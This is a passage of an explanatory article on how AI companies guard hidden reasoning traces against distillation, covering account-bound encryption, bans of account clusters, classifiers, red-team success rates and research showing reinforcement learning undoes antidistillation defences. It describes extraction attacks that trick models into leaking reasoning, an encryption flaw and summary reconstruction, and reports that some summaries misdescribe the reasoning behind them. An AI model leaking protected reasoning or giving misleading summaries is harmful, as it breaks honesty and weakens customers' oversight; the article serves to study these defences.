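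A separate check on Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 ties reasoning to the account that created it, or to linked accounts in the same organisation. A stranger who downloads a published session can no longer use one of these models to read the encrypted parts, including any passwords. The check also makes it harder for a banned distiller to continue from a new account with the sessions it has already collected.

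OpenAI also prevents older, less protected model families from reading the reasoning of newer ones, and Anthropic limits the transfer of reasoning traces from its more advanced models to weaker ones.

### Acting against groups of accounts

A distiller needs many traces but can spread its requests across many accounts. In February, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. At the peak of the July campaign against OpenAI, users averaged four matching requests, which would hardly stand out in any one account's history.

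OpenAI therefore looks for shared features among requests and accounts, and bans whole groups when it concludes they broke its rules. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, many more than before the summer, and shares clues with other AI companies. Anthropic sets stricter usage limits on accounts that repeatedly attempt extraction, and may ban them. It has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, often within two hours of a campaign's start.

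These totals show a lot of activity on both sides, but we can't tell from them what share of the distillers the companies find. An operator who loses one set of accounts can also open another.

OpenAI also changed its usage policies on 20 November to explicitly prohibit attempts to extract protected reasoning, including on someone else's behalf. Anyone who resells direct access to its models needs prior approval, but a company that only builds a model into its own app does not. Without the approval requirement, a reseller could pass on a distiller's requests mixed in with those of many other customers.

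### How much harder extraction has become

OpenAI tested its protections with six attacking models, which had access only to what an outside user sees and adapted their attacks to the target's responses. The table gives their average success rates.

| Reasoning the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, safeguards at release | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
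| From the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The model and the safeguards changed together, so the figures can't show how much of the improvement came from better training, the classifiers or the new rules about conversation history. OpenAI has started to apply some of the improved safeguards to the original GPT-6 Astra, and repeating the test on that model would help separate these effects.

Tying a trace to its conversation protects reasoning that a customer sends back later, so it should mainly help with earlier questions, where the success rate fell by a factor of 270. It can do little when the model leaks its reasoning in the response that reasoning was produced for, so the 25-fold drop for current questions probably came from training and classifiers.

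Even a low success rate can matter to someone who makes enough attempts. At the success rates in this test, 16,000 attempts, the number made at the July peak, would produce about 8,640 earlier traces from GPT-6 Astra and 32 from GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current question, the totals would be about 3,660 from GPT-6 Astra and 144 from GPT-6.2 Astra. Real campaigns may use weaker attacks than the test did, and account bans would cut many of them short, but new attacks could work better than those of the six attacking models.

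Anthropic estimates from real traffic that distillers now harvest 90% to 99% less data than before, though it calls the evidence early. The amount still getting out could be anywhere from a hundredth to a tenth of the old level. Radar Digital notes that Anthropic calculated the reduction from its own estimates of how much reasoning distillers had extracted. Those estimates would not include extraction that Anthropic failed to notice, and the total could also fall because some distillers switched to other companies' models.

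*Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers these safeguards roughly as robust as those that stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons. Automated attacks have beaten classifiers of that kind, so the comparison is encouraging but not a guarantee. Anthropic also acknowledges that it hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to bypass the full set of new protections and doesn't know how long the improvement will last.

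### Legitimate requests that get blocked

Anthropic says its classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. OpenAI's November document gives no false positive rate. This makes its security results harder to judge, because a service can stop more attacks by refusing more legitimate requests.

Even a wrongful-block rate below 0.1% can matter to an agent that sends hundreds of requests during one job. At exactly 0.1%, an agent that sends 200 requests would have about an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block, if every request carried the same risk. In practice, the risk is probably higher for someone debugging an agent, who may often ask the model why it did something, than for a program that sorts invoices, which has little reason to mention reasoning. An author who asks for PartyBot's inner notes might also trigger a classifier that looks for requests to reveal hidden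 thoughts.

Since 24 September, Anthropic has again charged customers for some requests that it blocks before Claude responds. These include requests blocked for suspected distillation, in categories where it measures a false positive rate below 0.1%. Charging makes repeated probing more expensive for attackers, but developers also pay when their legitimate requests are blocked.

### Software that edits its own history

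The rules about conversation history affect more developers, because programs often edit earlier messages for good reasons. Long conversations are slow and expensive, so an agent's software may replace old messages with a summary or trim long search results to the useful lines. It may also add reminders or change the available tools partway through a job.

Under the new rules, an edit near the start of a conversation can invalidate all the reasoning that follows. If the software shortens the fifth message of a 40-message task, the model may lose nearly all its reasoning. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model then has to redo that reasoning, which takes more time and money and can make its answers worse. Anthropic also warns of extra tokens, and advises developers to use its option for dropping blocks only while they update their software.

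OpenAI recommends that programs only add to the end of the conversation history. Both companies offer compaction features that shorten a conversation by condensing older messages without losing the reasoning that follows. Anthropic also lets developers add or remove tools without editing earlier messages. Some of these features are still in beta. People who use Claude through its website or Anthropic's own coding tool don't need to change anything. Developers who stop editing the history may save money, because the service can reuse work already done on unchanged text.

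Reasoning can also leak through compaction. According to Xint, a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process let researchers move reasoning traces between models (reported in Townsend, 2026, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*).

### Losing sight of what an agent is doing

O'Shei objects to the whole approach. He argues that users pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them when an agent works unsupervised for a long time. The trace is often the first sign that something is going wrong, so hiding it lets a bad process run longer before anybody notices. He thinks a trace can be useful in this way even though it isn't completely reliable.

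Most of this loss came earlier, when the companies replaced traces with summaries. The new protections mainly close unofficial ways to read what was already hidden. Panfilov and colleagues found that some summaries misdescribe the reasoning, which makes those summaries a poor substitute for the traces. Customers can still check an agent's actions, such as the files it changes and the commands it runs, but by the time a destructive command appears in that record, it may be too late to stop it.

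The provider can still read the full trace and run its own monitors on it. Customers have to trust the provider to notice problems that matter to them, such as an agent ignoring their company's internal rules. A customer who can't accept this can run an open-weight model instead, though it will usually be less capable.

### Traces that are visible but harder to copy

Another approach leaves the trace visible and tries to make it less useful for training. The best-known method is antidistillation sampling, which changes how the model picks each token. In simplified form:

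$$z'_v = z_v - \lambda d_v$$

Here $z_v$ is the model's score for a possible next token $v$, and a higher score makes that token more likely. The penalty $d_v$ estimates how much the token would help a student model learn, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2.0 and 1.8, and penalties of 1 and 0. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the scores become 1.5 and 1.8, so the second token, which would help the student less, becomes the more likely one.

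Users also see the altered text. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that the method can make a trace switch to another language partway through answering an English question. The final answer may still be correct, so a test that only checks answers would miss the damage. A user who wants to follow an agent's reasoning loses much of the benefit of having the trace.

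### Distillation followed by reinforcement learning

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers have tested such defences too early. The usual test measures the student model right after it has trained on the copied text, but a serious competitor would then train it further with reinforcement learning, as developers of reasoning models commonly do.

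The researchers first compared the two kinds of training on maths problems. Reinforcement learning alone nearly always beat distillation alone, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning did best. To see why, they measured how often a model solves a problem at least once in several attempts.

On a test with ten problems, a student model trained only with reinforcement learning might always solve six and never solve the other four, so it scores 60% however many attempts it gets. A distilled student might solve each problem half the time, so it averages 50% on a single attempt but almost 100% when it gets 64. Further reinforcement learning can make those occasional successes regular, but it has no correct answers to reward on a problem the model never solves. The copied reasoning therefore only has to be good enough for the student to solve the problems some of the time.

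Reinforcement learning after distillation considerably weakens antidistillation sampling. The researchers trained copies of a very small Qwen model, the students, on traces that the method had altered to different degrees. Straight after distillation, these students did worse than one trained on normal traces, but after reinforcement learning, those trained on lightly or moderately altered traces had almost caught up. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, and it cut the teacher's own performance by 86%. Even the lightest setting cut it by 10%, which the researchers think would be too much for a commercial service.

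They then tested whether summaries protect the reasoning behind them. A small model used each summary and final answer to write out what the full reasoning might have been. These reconstructions didn't have to match the real trace, as long as a student model could learn from them. In a test with open models, a 3-billion-parameter Llama student did worse on hard problems after training on the reconstructions than after training on full traces. After reinforcement learning, the gap had essentially disappeared.

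The same happened with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The researchers compared the results with full traces from those two models, which they had obtained through a variant of the encryption flaw. They also tried the method on Gemini Flash 3.6, but they had no full traces to compare because Google had already fixed the flaw. All three companies agreed that the results could be published.

OpenAI's experiment seems to contradict this, because its student trained on full traces stayed ahead of the one trained on summaries after reinforcement learning. But OpenAI didn't expand the summaries into longer reasoning, and it used only a small amount of reinforcement learning. The tasks also differed, since Javaheri and colleagues tested only maths. Their students had at most 3 billion parameters, and they didn't attack the companies' most capable models. Nobody has shown that reconstructed reasoning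 would close the gap in cybersecurity or for a large student. OpenAI says it is still testing other students and training procedures.

If reconstruction works at a larger scale, Anthropic's measure of success becomes less informative. A distiller who switched from stolen traces to ordinary summaries would extract less hidden reasoning but might still end up with almost as good a model.

Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any general defence applied to one response at a time can solve this, because the same information helps customers and distillers. For example, leaving steps out of a mathematical proof would hinder both a competitor and the mathematician who asked for it. They see more promise in restricting particular subjects. Claude Fable 5's refusal to answer cybersecurity questions reportedly stopped one attempt to copy its skills in that area. Summaries also remain useful for hiding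 passwords, whether or not they prevent distillation.

For everything else, the researchers recommend looking for patterns across many requests, as the UK AI Security Institute did for automated jailbreaks. In September they wrote that such systems seemed to detect campaigns only in hindsight. Anthropic now reports that it often closes accounts within two hours, which suggests that detection is improving, at least for the campaigns it recognises. Some distillers don't need the reasoning, because they ask a closed model to grade their own model's answers and use the grades for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's new policies ban this when the aim is to build a competing model, but a single grading request looks the same whether it comes from a teacher or a rival company.
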